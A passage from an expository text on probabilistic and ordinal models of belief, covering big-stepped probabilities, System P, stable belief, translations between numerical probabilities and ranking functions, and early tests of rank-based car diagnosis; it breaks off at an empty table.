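Suppose a person believes whatever is more probable than not given what she has learned, C. Let s be the most probable state that C leaves open. Since s is more probable than all the other open states together, she believes exactly the propositions true in s. Anything that follows from propositions true in s is also true in s, so her beliefs are closed under deduction, whatever C is. If the parcel does not come today, she believes that it will come tomorrow, which has probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If it does not come tomorrow either, she believes that it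 will come the day after, which then has probability 0.7.

Most distributions do not behave like this. Suppose someone draws a ball at random from an urn containing 4 red, 3 green and 3 blue balls. "Red or green" and "red or blue" each have probability 0.7, and "green or blue" has probability 0.6. All three are more probable than not, but no colour makes all three true. This example also violates the Or rule of System P. Red has probability 4/7 given "red or green" and also given "red or blue", but only 0.4 given that the ball has one of the three colours.

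Benferhat, Dubois and Prade (1999), in *Possibilistic and Standard Probabilistic Semantics of Conditional Knowledge Bases*, used big-stepped probabilities to interpret default rules. They read "if A, normally B" as "given A, B is more probable than not". Cautious monotonicity, for example, then holds because if B and C are both true in the most probable A-state, that state is also the most probable one in which A and B are true, so one should still expect C. They proved that a rule can be derived in System P from a finite set of rules exactly when it holds in every big-stepped distribution that satisfies the whole set, so the semantics needs neither infinitesimals nor probabilities that tend to 1.

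In a single big-stepped distribution, the most probable state settles every question, so the person always has an opinion. She believes either that red birds fly or that they do not. System P is cautious because it accepts only conclusions that hold in every big-stepped distribution the rules allow. The rules about birds and penguins allow some distributions in which she believes red birds fly and others in which she believes they do not, so System P draws neither conclusion.

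The theorem assumes a finite number of yes-or-no variables. Doder (2011), in *A Logic with Big-Stepped Probabilities That Can Model Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, restates it and gives a complete set of axioms and inference rules for big-stepped probabilities. Two of the rules need infinitely many premises, because some contradictions can't be derived from finitely many. For example, no real-valued probability of A can be both positive and at most 1/n for every n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Any finite number of these conditions can hold together, so a proof that uses only finitely many of them could never derive a contradiction. A positive infinitesimal satisfies them all, so they are consistent in the hyperreals.

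### How small the numbers get

Big-stepped probabilities have to shrink very quickly. Let x be the probability of the least probable of n states. The next state up has a probability greater than x. The one above that must exceed the sum of both, so it is greater than 2x, and the following ones are greater than 4x, 8x and so on. The total is therefore greater than

x × (1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻²) = 2ⁿ⁻¹ × x.

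Since the total is 1, x is less than 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. For the parcel, with five states, the limit is 1/16, which causes no difficulty. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible combinations, so the least probable one must have probability below 1/2¹⁰²³, or about 10⁻³⁰⁸. This is roughly the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic stores at full precision. With twenty variables, the smallest probability written as a decimal would begin with more than 315,000 zeros.

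No evidence could support such a figure. It is a real number, but only its place in the order matters, because two big-stepped distributions that order the states the same way lead to the same beliefs in every context. Big-stepped distributions therefore avoid infinitesimals only in a rather formal sense.

The ban on ties is at least as restrictive. If we add a fair coin toss to the description of the parcel, each state splits into two equally probable halves, so the distribution is no longer big-stepped.

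Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2004), in *Ordinal and Probabilistic Representations of Acceptance*, suggest grouping states into clusters, because they do not expect raw data to have big-stepped distributions. The first cluster is the smallest set of states that is more probable than all the others combined, the second is the smallest such set among the remaining states, and so on. This can work where some outcomes are typical, but the choice of clusters is arbitrary for a fair lottery and for the urn, where any two colours together are more probable than the third.

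They therefore answer Kyburg that people may reason from default rules about planes, which usually do not crash, but should not do so about lotteries, where no outcome is typical.

The line between everyday cases and lotteries is less clear than this suggests, because enough everyday cases together make a lottery. Suppose each flight independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing. It is sensible to believe that tonight's flight will land safely, and equally sensible to believe this about each of the next ten million flights, but the probability that all ten million land safely is about 0.00005.

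### Adding a common part

Dubois and colleagues trace the difficulty to a rule that every comparative probability obeys: if C excludes both A and B, then "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C" exactly when A is at least as likely as B.

A coin shows how badly this rule combines with closure under deduction. Heads and tails are equally likely, and there is a tiny chance that the coin lands on its edge. "Heads or edge" is therefore more likely than tails, so a person who believes whatever is more likely than its negation believes that the coin will not land tails. By the same reasoning, she believes that it will not land heads. If her beliefs are closed under deduction, she also believes that it will land on its edge.

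Dubois and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Suppose that an ordering obeys the rule, is transitive and makes any two propositions comparable, and that the beliefs it yields are closed under deduction in every context. If there are more than two states, the ordering cannot contain any ties, except perhaps between the two least likely states. The only probabilities that meet these conditions are therefore the big-stepped distributions, with that one tie allowed.

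David Lewis introduced a different kind of ordering in his 1973 work on counterfactual conditionals. Dubois and colleagues call it a possibility relation. It compares two propositions by their most plausible states. With finitely many states, every ranking function produces such an ordering. Adding the same states to two propositions never reverses their order, but it can make them tie. "Heads or edge" is as possible as "tails" because heads and tails tie, so the person sensibly suspends judgement between heads and tails and believes only that the coin will not land on its edge.

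The drawback is that a possibility ordering doesn't reflect the number of cases. In the million-ticket lottery, it ranks a win by someone who holds 500,000 tickets no higher than a win by someone who holds one.

If we insist on closure, however, we have little choice in how to represent beliefs. Dubois and colleagues start from a much looser kind of ordering, in which some propositions may be incomparable, and require only that the resulting beliefs be consistent and closed under deduction in every context. They prove that a family of possibility orderings always reproduces those beliefs, if a proposition counts as believed when every member of the family supports it. This explains why ranks, default rules and big-stepped probabilities keep giving the same results.

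Comparative probability, for its part, is not simply probability without the numbers. De Finetti conjectured that every complete and transitive ordering of finitely many states that respects common parts, and puts nothing below a contradiction, agrees with some probability function. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted this with an ordering of the 32 propositions that one can form from five states. Call the states a, b, c, d and e. Their ordering contains these four comparisons:

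- "a or c" is more likely than d.
- "a or d" is more likely than "b or c".
- "c or d" is more likely than "a or e".
- "b or e" is more likely than "a, c or d".

If probabilities agreed with all four comparisons, the probabilities on the left would add up to more than those on the right. But both sides contain a, c and d twice, and b and e once, so the two sums are equal. The conflict comes from the four comparisons together, and the rule about common parts does not exclude that combination. The same can happen with any larger number of states, which is why Conder and Slinko (2004) describe comparative probability as a broader concept than probability.

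### Keeping count of the error

To keep ordinary probabilities, one can instead give up closure and track how much certainty each inference loses. De Finetti's notion of coherence, which he explained through betting, suits this. A bet on B given A at a price of 0.95 pays 1 if both are true and nothing if A is true and B is false. If A is false, the bet is called off and the bettor gets her 0.95 back. Biazzo, Gilio and colleagues (2001), in *Probabilistic Logic under Coherence, Model-Theoretic Probabilistic Logic, and Default Reasoning*, call a set of such prices coherent if no combination of bets guarantees a loss, ignoring cases in which every bet is called off. The price is meaningful even if A has probability 0, because it isn't computed as a ratio of probabilities.

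*Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P* works out the exact range of probabilities that each rule of System P allows for its conclusion. For the Or rule, suppose that C has a probability of at least 0.95 given A and at least 0.95 given B. The probability of C given "A or B" is lowest when A and B share all the cases where C is true and no others. Suppose all cases are equally likely, A and B share 95 cases with C, and each has 5 more of its own without C. Then C holds in 95 of the 100 cases of A and 95 of the 100 cases of B, but in only 95 of the 105 cases of "A or B". The conclusion therefore has a probability of at least 95/105, or about 0.905, and the possible error has grown from 0.05 to about 0.095.

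For premises with probabilities x and y, the bound is 1 / (1/x + 1/y − 1). The urn reaches this bound, since x = y = 4/7 gives exactly 0.4. The error also grows with the number of conditions. With twenty overlapping conditions instead of two, built in the same way, C holds in 95 of 195 cases, less than half.

The And rule is simpler, because the conjunction's probability of error is at most the sum of the premises' probabilities of error. Two premises at 0.95 give a conjunction of at least 0.90. In the million-ticket lottery, the first thousand tickets will all lose with probability 0.999, and a person may well act on that. For all the tickets, the errors of one in a million add up to 1, so the lower bound on the conjunction's probability is 0 and no contradiction arises. But she can no longer treat a conclusion as simply established, since she has to remember how many premises went into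 it.

This approach also leads back to System P when the error is 0. Biazzo and colleagues prove that coherent reasoning from rules that each have conditional probability 1 gives exactly the conclusions of System P, without infinitesimals or big-stepped probabilities. In their example, all penguins are birds, birds fly with probability 1, and penguins fly with probability at most 0.05. These probabilities are coherent, but they force penguins to have probability 0 among birds. The textbook ratio formula would then give nothing useful about penguins, because it divides by their probability. Under coherence the bound of 0.05 still holds, because a conditional probability is treated as a bet that applies only if there is a penguin. The exceptions have probability 0, like tickets in an infinite lottery under Popper's axioms, and conditional probability again takes the place of infinitesimals.

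### Beliefs that survive new evidence

In 2013 Hannes Leitgeb proposed a rule that keeps closure and works with any probability distribution over finitely many states. He calls a proposition stable if its probability stays above some threshold, say 1/2, after one learns anything consistent with it. His rule is to believe whatever follows from the logically strongest stable proposition.

At a threshold of 1/2, a proposition is stable if each of its states is more probable than all the states outside it together. Each state has to pass because the most damaging evidence consistent with the proposition rules out all of its states except the least probable, and none of the states outside it. Suppose a coin lands heads or tails with probability 0.4995 each and on its edge with probability 0.001. Then "heads or tails" is stable, but neither "heads" nor "tails" is. The agent believes that the coin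 will not land on its edge, as she would if she used ranks. In a fair lottery, any proposition that leaves out a ticket fails the test, because that ticket is as probable as any ticket it includes, so she has no belief about who will win.

A similar condition determines when a plain threshold gives deductively closed beliefs. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, study someone who believes every proposition whose probability is at least some threshold above 1/2. They prove that her beliefs are closed under deduction exactly when every state in the least probable proposition she believes is more probable than that proposition's negation. In their example, four states have probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9 work, but 0.65 does not. At 0.65 she believes that the first or third state holds and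 that the first or fourth holds, but not the conjunction, which has a probability of only 0.6.

So if her strongest belief leaves n states open, its probability must be greater than n/(n + 1). Describing the states in more detail can therefore force her to give up a belief. Suppose that the person who tosses the coin also thinks about an unrelated raffle with 1,000 tickets. "The coin will not land on its edge" now leaves 2,000 states open, so its probability would have to be above 2000/2001, or about 0.9995. Its probability is only 0.999, so she has to stop believing it, although she has learned nothing about the coin. Ranks do not have this problem. If the edge has rank 1 and every raffle ticket has rank 0, the edge still has rank 1 in the more detailed description.

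Stable belief also changes in odd ways. When new evidence arrives, the person conditionalizes and applies the rule again. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* illustrates this with the urn of 4 red, 3 green and 3 blue balls. At first she has no belief about the colour. If she learns that the ball is red or blue, red becomes stable with probability 4/7, and she believes that the ball is not blue. If she learns that it is green, she also believes that it is not blue. So she would believe "not blue" whether she learned that the ball is green or that it is not, but she does not believe it now, which breaks the Or rule. Learning "red or blue" also makes her start believing "not blue" even though it lowers the probability of "not blue" from 0.7 to 0.57.

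In return, the rule respects rational monotonicity, so she keeps her beliefs when she learns something she had not ruled out. Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin showed in 2012 that, given some plausible assumptions, beliefs that track conditionalization cannot satisfy both principles. They gave up rational monotonicity. Their own rule excludes a state if the most probable state is more than q times as probable, for a fixed number q. The resulting logic is exactly System P, again without infinitesimals.

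Suppose that q is 3 and the urn holds 4 red balls, 2 green and 1 blue. The person excludes blue, because red is four times as probable, but she does not exclude green. If she then learns that the ball is not red, the most probable remaining colour is green, which is only twice as probable as blue, so she gives up her belief that the ball is not blue. This seems easier to accept than the behaviour of stable belief, since her belief rested on a comparison with red, which the evidence has ruled out.

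The main theorem in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* concerns functions that assign to each possible piece of evidence the strongest proposition a person would then believe. It gives conditions, stated without probabilities, that such a function meets exactly when some probability distribution produces it by Leitgeb's rule. The conditions are a variant of one Dana Scott devised in 1964 to exclude orderings like that of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg. Roughly, if two lists of propositions have the same length and each state appears as often in one as in the other, the ordering may not place every proposition in the first list above its counterpart in the second. The four comparisons above violate Scott's condition.

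Checking such a condition requires counting states across whole lists, and the paper acknowledges that its description is less qualitative than the usual ones and has some probability built into it. The same methods yield axioms for statements of the form "A is at least k times as likely as B", for any fixed rational number k. With k = 10, these statements compare ordinary probabilities by powers of ten, and two propositions that are each a tenth as likely as another can still be a fifth as likely when combined.

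## Translating numerical probabilities into ranks

Many working systems already contain numerical probabilities. A common example is the belief network, a graph in which each variable has a probability conditional on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. Adnan Darwiche and Moisés Goldszmidt's *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning* gives several reasons for turning such numbers into ranks. Experts may find ranks easier to supply than exact probabilities, users may find orders of magnitude easier to understand, and calculating with small whole numbers may be faster.

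Any translation needs a value for ε. When we derived the laws of ranks from polynomials, ε tended to 0, but that doesn't work for actual figures. Every positive real probability, even 0.001, is infinitely larger than any infinitesimal, so it gets rank 0. A tiny real ε has nearly the same effect. If all the probabilities in a network lie between 0.05 and 0.95, any ε below 0.05 gives them all rank 0. A person who adopts those ranks believes only what is certain.

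Real networks contain many such probabilities, so getting informative ranks requires fixing ε at an ordinary number such as 0.1 and reasoning as if low probabilities were extremely low. Darwiche and Goldszmidt make this assumption explicitly and examine its consequences.

### The rule and its boundaries

By their rule, a probability p gets rank k if

εᵏ⁺¹ < p ≤ εᵏ.

To find k, divide p by ε repeatedly until the result is greater than 1. The rank is one less than the number of divisions. For p = 0.004 and ε = 0.1, the results are 0.04, 0.4 and 4, so the rank is 2. A probability of 0 gets rank ∞. With ε at 0.1, the rule works out as follows:

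| Probability | Rank | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1, up to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.01, up to 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Above 0.001, up to 0.01 | 2 | 0.004 |
| Above 0.0001, up to 0.001 | 3 | 0.0005 |
| 0 | ∞ | 0 |

The appendix to *Action Networks* (2013) approximates a probability p as C × εᵏ, and the rank k leaves out the coefficient C. At ε = 0.1, the probabilities 0.1 and 0.011 both have rank 1, although the first is about nine times the second. The probabilities 0.011 and 0.009 are much closer but have different ranks.

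Henrion, Provan and colleagues (2013), in *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning*, place the boundary differently. They give p rank k if εᵏ > p ≥ εᵏ⁺¹. This changes the rank only of exact powers of ε, but people who estimate probabilities tend to choose round numbers. At ε = 0.2, a probability of 0.2 gets rank 1 from Darwiche and Goldszmidt and rank 0 from Henrion and colleagues. (Read strictly, the second inequality gives a probability of 1 the rank −1, so certainty needs an exception.)

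The engineer in Goldszmidt and Pearl's 1996 paper, who keeps only the position of the leading digit, would get different ranks. The leading digit of 0.5 is in the first decimal place, so heads and tails both get rank 1, which means she disbelieves both. To fix this, she has to subtract the lowest rank from every rank.

Darwiche and Goldszmidt's rule has the same problem with variables that have many values. At ε = 0.1, each face of a fair twenty-sided die has probability 0.05 and so gets rank 1, although one of them must come up. Yes-or-no variables avoid the problem if ε is below 0.5, because at least one value has probability 0.5 or more and so gets rank 0. For other variables, dividing every probability by the largest before translating solves it.

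### Rounding last and rounding first

We can translate every probability into a rank at the start and calculate with ranks, or calculate with probabilities and translate only the answer. The second method is enough for someone who only wants to present a result simply, but it doesn't reduce the expert's effort or the amount of computing.

If ε is infinitesimal, both methods give the same answer. Spohn explains why by treating a rank as the logarithm of a probability, with a base smaller than 1. The rules for products and quotients hold whatever the base, but the minimum law holds only if the base is infinitesimal, because then even a thousandfold difference in probability makes only an infinitesimal difference to the logarithm. (Strictly, the agreement requires the rank to be the exponent of ε whatever the coefficient, as in Spohn's definition. By Darwiche and Goldszmidt's inequality, ε²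 has rank 2 but ε² + ε² has rank 1, even if ε is infinitesimal.)

With a real ε, the two methods can give different results. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a machine can stop for any of a hundred mutually exclusive reasons, each with probability 0.0005. The probability that it stops is 0.05, which has rank 1. Each reason has rank 3, so the minimum law gives "the machine stops" rank 3 as well. Rank 3 means a probability of at most 0.001, which is at least fifty times too low.

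When the minimum law errs, it always gives a rank that is too high, because a sum is at least as large as its largest term. Two terms are enough to cause an error if they lie close to a boundary between ranks. For example, two mutually exclusive reasons with probability 0.06 both have rank 1, but their combined probability is 0.12, which has rank 0.

Goldszmidt and Pearl acknowledge that small probabilities do not accumulate in their calculus, but consider this usually tolerable in everyday reasoning, where chains of inference are fairly short. In the machine example, however, the error comes from the number of alternative reasons, a hundred, and appears in a single step of inference.

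For products, the error goes the other way, because adding ranks can overestimate the probability. Ten independent events of probability 0.5 have rank 0 each, so their ranks add up to 0, but the probability that all ten happen is about 0.00098, which has rank 3. A probability of rank k is at most εᵏ, so a product is at most ε raised to the sum of the ranks, but it can be much smaller. Ten independent events of probability 0.11 also have rank 0 each, and their joint probability has rank 9.

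Rounding first may not be the method at fault here. If the ten events are tosses of a fair coin, each of the 1,024 possible sequences has probability 0.00098, so rounding last gives every sequence rank 3, which is the same mistake as giving every ticket in the million-ticket lottery rank 6. Rounding first gives every sequence rank 0, which is consistent and misleads only someone who takes rank 0 to mean "quite likely".

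Mixing the methods is worse than using either alone. Suppose that B has probability 0.11, of which 0.09 belongs to "A and B" and 0.02 to "B without A". If we translate all three figures at ε = 0.1, B gets rank 0 and both of its parts get rank 1. Subtracting the rank of B then gives both A and not-A rank 1 given B. Someone who learns B would therefore disbelieve both, although A now has a probability of about 0.82. To avoid this, we have to set the rank of B to the minimum of its parts' ranks and ignore B's own probability.

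### A message passed along a line

Darwiche and Goldszmidt analysed two small networks in which the results diverge. One is a chain of yes-or-no variables, each of which matches the one before it with probability 0.8. It could describe a yes-or-no message whispered along a line of people, each of whom reverses it with probability 0.2.

Suppose we know that the original message was "yes". Each link shrinks the distance between the probability of "yes" and 0.5 to six tenths of what it was. After d links the probability is therefore

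0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6ᵈ,

which is 0.8 after one link, 0.68 after two, 0.61 after three and 0.503 after ten. The tenth listener has heard almost nothing about the original.

Translating the network at ε = 0.2 gives a correct repetition rank 0 and a garbled one rank 1. The message reaches the end wrong if an odd number of people garble it, and the least disbelieved way for that to happen is a single mistake, which has rank 1. So anyone who calculates with ranks believes to degree 1 that the last person heard "yes", however long the line is.

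The error accumulates because, in a line of ten links, the single mistake can happen in ten places. The probability of exactly one mistake is about 0.27, and larger odd numbers of mistakes add another 0.23, for a total of 0.497. Rounding to ranks only at the end gives a different result as early as the second link, where "no" has probability 0.32 and therefore rank 0, so we have no belief either way. With Henrion and colleagues' boundary, a garbled repetition has rank 0, so even the first listener's message would leave us undecided.

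In general, belief computed with ranks is as strong at the end of such a chain as its weakest link. This does less harm when the links are reliable. If each person garbles the message with probability 0.01 and ε is 0.1, the ranks give belief of degree 2 at every distance. If the probabilities are computed first and rounded to ranks at the end, belief falls to degree 1 at the second link and lasts through the eleventh, because the probability of error first exceeds 0.1 at the twelfth. Goldszmidt and Pearl's tolerance for short chains is reasonable in cases like this.

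### Several reports of one cause

The other network is a fork, in which one cause has several effects that are independent of one another once we know whether the cause is present. Suppose the cause is a burst water main, which has probability 0.04. Each house in the street reports low pressure with probability 0.8 if the main has burst and 0.2 if it has not. Given that several houses report low pressure, we want to find the probability that the main has burst and the probability that the next house will also report low pressure.

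The odds of a burst main start at 0.04/0.96, or 1 to 24, and each report multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4. After three reports the odds are 64 to 24, so the probability of a burst is 0.73. The probability for the next house is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability of a burst.

For ranks, Darwiche and Goldszmidt's published example gives the cause rank 5. But 0.04 is 0.2², so by their own rule it has rank 2 at ε = 0.2. Rank 5 would mean a probability of at most 0.00032, less than a hundredth of the figure in the numerical version, so the published comparison makes ranks look much slower to respond than they are. (The text also has the forecast for the next effect becoming neutral after six observations, where the equations give five.)

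The burst main has rank 2, so its two-sided rank starts at −2, and each report of low pressure adds 1. The forecast for the next house adds the rank of each possible cause to the rank of the effect given that cause, and uses the lower total. The table compares the two calculations. Positive two-sided ranks mean belief and negative ones mean disbelief.

| Reports | Probability of burst main | Two-sided rank of burst main | Probability that next house reports | Two-sided rank of next report |
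|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | −2 | 0.22 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.14 | −1 | 0.29 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.73 | +1 | 0.64 | +1 |
| 4 | 0.91 | +2 | 0.75 | +1 |
| 5 | 0.98 | +3 | 0.79 | +1 |
| 6 | 0.99 | +4 | 0.80 | +1 |

The ranks of the cause follow its probability quite well. They rise slightly too fast, because one rank stands for a factor of 5 and each report supplies only a factor of 4. The forecast for the next house changes abruptly, staying at −1 after the first report, rising to 0 after the second and +1 after the third, and then stopping. Once someone believes to degree 1 that the main has burst, further reports can't strengthen the forecast, because the link between the main and a house has strength 1.

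The stop distorts little, since the probability of a further report also levels off just below 0.8, but the ranks lose the gradual approach to that level. They also produce beliefs that rounding last would not. Before any report, the probability that the next house reports low pressure is 0.224, and after any number of reports, the probability that it doesn't is still above 0.2. At ε = 0.2 these probabilities all have rank 0, so rounding last never yields a belief about the next house.

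Once a belief is firm enough, some further evidence makes no difference to other variables. Darwiche and Goldszmidt thought an algorithm might save time by ignoring that evidence.

### Keeping the order of probabilities

Rounding first can also reverse the order of two propositions. Giang and Shenoy, in *On Transformations between Probability and Spohnian Disbelief Functions*, take four possible worlds with probabilities 0.5185, 0.2308, 0.1538 and 0.0969. At ε = 0.2 their ranks are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The disjunction of the third and fourth worlds has probability 0.2507, so it is more probable than the second world, but it has rank 1 and the second world has rank 0.

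Giang and Shenoy propose a translation that preserves order and doesn't use ε. They list the worlds from most to least probable, give the first one rank 0, and raise the rank by one whenever the world just ranked is more probable than all the remaining worlds together. In the example, the first world's probability of 0.5185 exceeds the remaining 0.4815, so the second world gets rank 1. Its 0.2308 doesn't exceed the remaining 0.2507, so the third world also gets rank 1. Its 0.1538 does exceed the remaining 0.0969, so the fourth gets rank 2. The disjunction now has rank 1, the same as the second world, and the reversal is gone. They prove that no other order-preserving translation produces more distinct ranks. Every world in a big-stepped distribution gets its own rank, and every ticket in a fair lottery gets rank 0.

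This translation loses the order of magnitude. If there are only two possibilities, the less likely one gets rank 1 whether its probability is 0.4 or one in a million. As with big-stepped probabilities, adding an unrelated coin toss also changes the result. Two worlds with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 get ranks 0 and 1, but the four worlds that include the toss all get rank 0. The procedure also would not avoid numerical work, because it needs the probability of every world, and a network of twenty yes-or-no variables has more than a million worlds.

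### From ranks back to numbers

Someone who has reasoned with ranks may still need probabilities, for example to price a bet. At ε = 0.1, rank 1 could stand for any probability above 0.01 and up to 0.1, so they have to choose a number from that range.

The obvious way to turn ranks into probabilities is to give each world of rank k a weight of εᵏ and scale the weights so that they add up to 1. This can make a disbelieved proposition probable. Suppose that one world has rank 0 and twenty have rank 1. If ε = 0.1, the first world has a weight of 1 and the other twenty have a total weight of 2. The proposition that one of the twenty is actual is disbelieved, since its rank is 1, but its probability is 2/3.

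Giang and Shenoy avoid this by letting the size of each step depend on the number of worlds. They start from 1 and, at each rank in turn, divide by one more than the number of worlds at that rank. With one world at rank 0, two at rank 1 and one at rank 2, the weights are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 per world. Scaled to add up to 1, the four worlds' probabilities are about 0.545, 0.182, 0.182 and 0.091. A proposition with a lower rank is always more probable than one with a higher rank.

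Those are also the ranks that their other translation produced from the four probabilities above, so we can see what a round trip does:

| World | Original probability | Rank | Probability after translating back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5185 | 0 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0.2308 | 1 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 0.1538 | 1 | 0.182 |
| 4 | 0.0969 | 2 | 0.091 |

No method can always recover the original probabilities from the ranks, because there are uncountably many probability distributions over the four worlds and only countably many ways to rank them. The recovered probabilities are close to the originals in this example because the originals were moderate. If a patient has a disease with probability one in a million, the disease gets rank 1 and its absence gets rank 0, and converting these ranks back gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

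The same thing happens to a rank that someone assigned directly. Giang and Shenoy use only the order of the ranks, so a disease that a doctor disbelieves to degree 3 gets a probability of 1/3, as it would at degree 1 or degree 30. They describe this as cautious, since each less believed world gets the largest probability that the order permits. But this seems to misread the doctor's opinion, because the gaps between ranks determine how many positive tests would change her mind. Giang and Shenoy do prove that if she turns her ranks into probabilities, conditionalizes on a proposition she learns, and translates back, she gets the ranks that Spohn's rule would have given her, except that any gaps between them have closed.

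Henrion and colleagues only needed a score for a diagnosis, so they used a cruder method that divides the probability equally among the faults with the lowest rank and gives every other fault 0. If two faults tie for the lowest rank, each gets 1/2. This is adequate for scoring, but the numbers are unsuitable as a person's own probabilities, because ordinary evidence can never raise a probability of 0.

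### What depends on ε

If ranks could be fractions, the choice of ε would matter much less. The logarithm of 0.04 is about 1.4 with base 0.1 and 0.7 with base 0.01, and since doubling every rank leaves a person's beliefs unchanged, the two ranks would express the same opinion in different units. Adding ranks would also match multiplying probabilities exactly. Ten independent events of probability 0.5 would have ranks of about 0.3 each, which add up to about 3.

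But if ranks could be fractions, people could rarely suspend judgement. Someone who gives two possibilities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would slightly disbelieve the second, because its logarithm is positive even after we divide both probabilities by 0.6. Rounding down allows suspended judgement in more cases, and ε determines which ones. With ε at 0.1, a person disbelieves whatever has a probability of 0.1 or less, so she disbelieves that the water main has burst. With ε at 0.01, she has no opinion on whether it has.

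Fractional ranks would not correct sums either. With the machine's hundred reasons for stopping, the minimum law would still be wrong by a factor of a hundred. That is two ranks at ε = 0.1, one at 0.01, and a third of a rank at one in a million. The same error spans fewer ranks when ε is smaller because each rank covers a wider range of probabilities.

Giang and Shenoy's work gives an idea of how small ε would have to be to rule out reversals. They show that weights of εᵏ respect the order of the ranks if ε is 1/(m + 1), where m is the largest number of worlds that share a rank. With twenty worlds at one rank, ε would be 1/21. In a network of twenty yes-or-no variables, m could be in the hundreds of thousands. An ε that small would give rank 0 to almost every probability an expert is likely to write down. A larger ε keeps more of the expert's information but makes the calculations less accurate.

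One could avoid translating by asking people for ranks directly. Go and Anderson (2026) did this in *What I Disbelieve* with 168 students online and 63 in a laboratory. The students rated their surprise, from 0 to infinity, at propositions such as a September day in Boston reaching a given temperature, and later gave percentages for the same propositions. The base that best turned the percentages into ranks was 0.001 for the online group and 0.0002 for the laboratory group. But the logarithmic curve explained only about 4 per cent of the variation online, and in the laboratory it fit worse than a flat line. Go and Anderson had also compressed the ranks to limit the effect of enormous answers, so that a 10 counted as about 3, which by itself lowers the base.

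Disbelief began at a far higher probability than those bases suggest, and the threshold varied with the topic. It was about 0.2 for a colleague's taste in music and about 0.35 for temperatures, so a single ε would not have suited both.

The students also did not combine ranks by the minimum law. When asked about meeting a native of Quebec who speaks only one language, the online group gave median ranks of 5 to Spanish, 10 to Urdu and 8 to "Spanish or Urdu". These ranks also break the laws of probability, because a disjunction can't be less likely than one of its parts. Anyone who collects ranks from experts would do better to ask about each possibility separately and calculate the ranks of the disjunctions.

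## A car that will not start: two tests of ranks against numbers

Calculating with ranks at a fixed ε goes wrong in some small networks, such as the line of whispered messages. In 1994 two teams tested how much this matters in practice, and both chose the problem of finding out why a car will not start. Henrion and colleagues wrote one of the papers, and the other is Darwiche and Goldszmidt's *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning*. Both appeared at that year's Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. (The date 2013 belongs to the online copies of the conference's older papers.)

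The tests are not fully independent. Both teams calculated ranks with CNETS, a program from Darwiche's laboratory at Rockwell, and their networks probably have a common origin. Henrion's team got theirs from David Heckerman of Microsoft Research, and Darwiche and Goldszmidt got theirs from the Bayesian group there.

### Four claimed advantages

Supporters of ranks claimed that they were easier than numerical probabilities for experts to supply and for users to understand, and faster to calculate with. They also argued that ranks should make conclusions more robust, since small errors in the inputs rarely change a rank. Experts could also state their ignorance explicitly by giving rank 0 to both an event and its negation.

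Henrion and colleagues called these claims largely untested, and neither 1994 experiment tested any of them directly. The researchers did not ask mechanics for ranks, show drivers explanations or time the programs. Henrion's team expected only modest gains in speed, because a 1992 analysis by Darwiche suggested that exact calculation is in general as hard with ranks as with probabilities. To measure the loss of accuracy from using ranks, both teams translated a numerical network into ranks and checked whether the diagnoses stayed the same.

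### Twelve faults and 116 cases

The network that Henrion and colleagues used has nine faults: bad spark plugs, a bad distributor, a bad fuel line, a bad fuel pump, a bad starter, a bad battery, a bad alternator, a loose fan belt, and an empty tank. It also has three "leak" events, which stand for the unlisted causes of the car failing to start, the engine failing to turn over, and the charging system failing.

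The ten possible findings are ordered by the effort needed to get them, from whether the engine starts to the state of the alternator. For each of the twelve faults, counting the leaks, the team wrote down the most likely value of every finding. They then deleted the findings one at a time, starting with the one that took the most effort, until only the failure to start was left. Four of the faults are also findings, so for those they left out the finding that would have revealed the fault. Eight faults therefore produced ten cases each and four produced nine each, for a total of 116 cases.

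The original fault probabilities averaged 0.00036. To test how well ranks work when faults are more common, the team multiplied the odds of every fault by 10, 50, 100, 300 and 1,000, which made six versions of the network, counting the original.

A method's score on a case was the probability it gave to the true fault. For ranks, the probability was split equally among the lowest-ranked faults, which the team called the plausible set, so the score was 0 if the true fault was outside that set.

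### Why a larger ε did better

The best ε was not obvious beforehand, because a smaller ε makes the minimum law more accurate but a larger one keeps more of the original information. The original fault probabilities range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. They cover three ranks at ε = 0.1 but only two at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.0001, the most common faults have rank 0 even before anyone has examined the car.

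The team tried 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 on an initial set of 72 cases, and the larger values did better. The scores at 0.1 and 0.2 were identical, and slightly higher than those at 0.01 and 0.001, which were also identical to each other. So the detail lost by rounding mattered more than the error in the minimum law. When the team put the rounded fault probabilities into an ordinary probability program, the results were very similar to those from CNETS, so replacing sums by minimums did little harm here. This is unsurprising because the network has short chains and few loops.

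They used 0.1 for the remaining comparisons. This slightly favours ranks, because they chose that value for its score on cases of the same kind.

### Matching scores

The plausible set shrank from an average of 7 faults with one finding to 1.21 with ten. Over the same range, the average probability of the true fault rose from about 0.15 to about 0.47, with similar curves for ranks and numbers. Ranks scored slightly higher for intermediate numbers of findings, but not significantly.

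A score of 0.47 is low when every finding is available. Henrion and colleagues say this is because the network cannot tell some classes of fault apart. But with ten findings, the ranks nearly always gave a plausible set with a single member, so an average of 0.47 means the true fault was missing from the set in at least four cases out of ten.

The match between the methods lasted until the faults became fairly common:

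| Odds multiplied by | Average fault probability | Largest fault probability | Its rank at ε = 0.1 | Ranks compared with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
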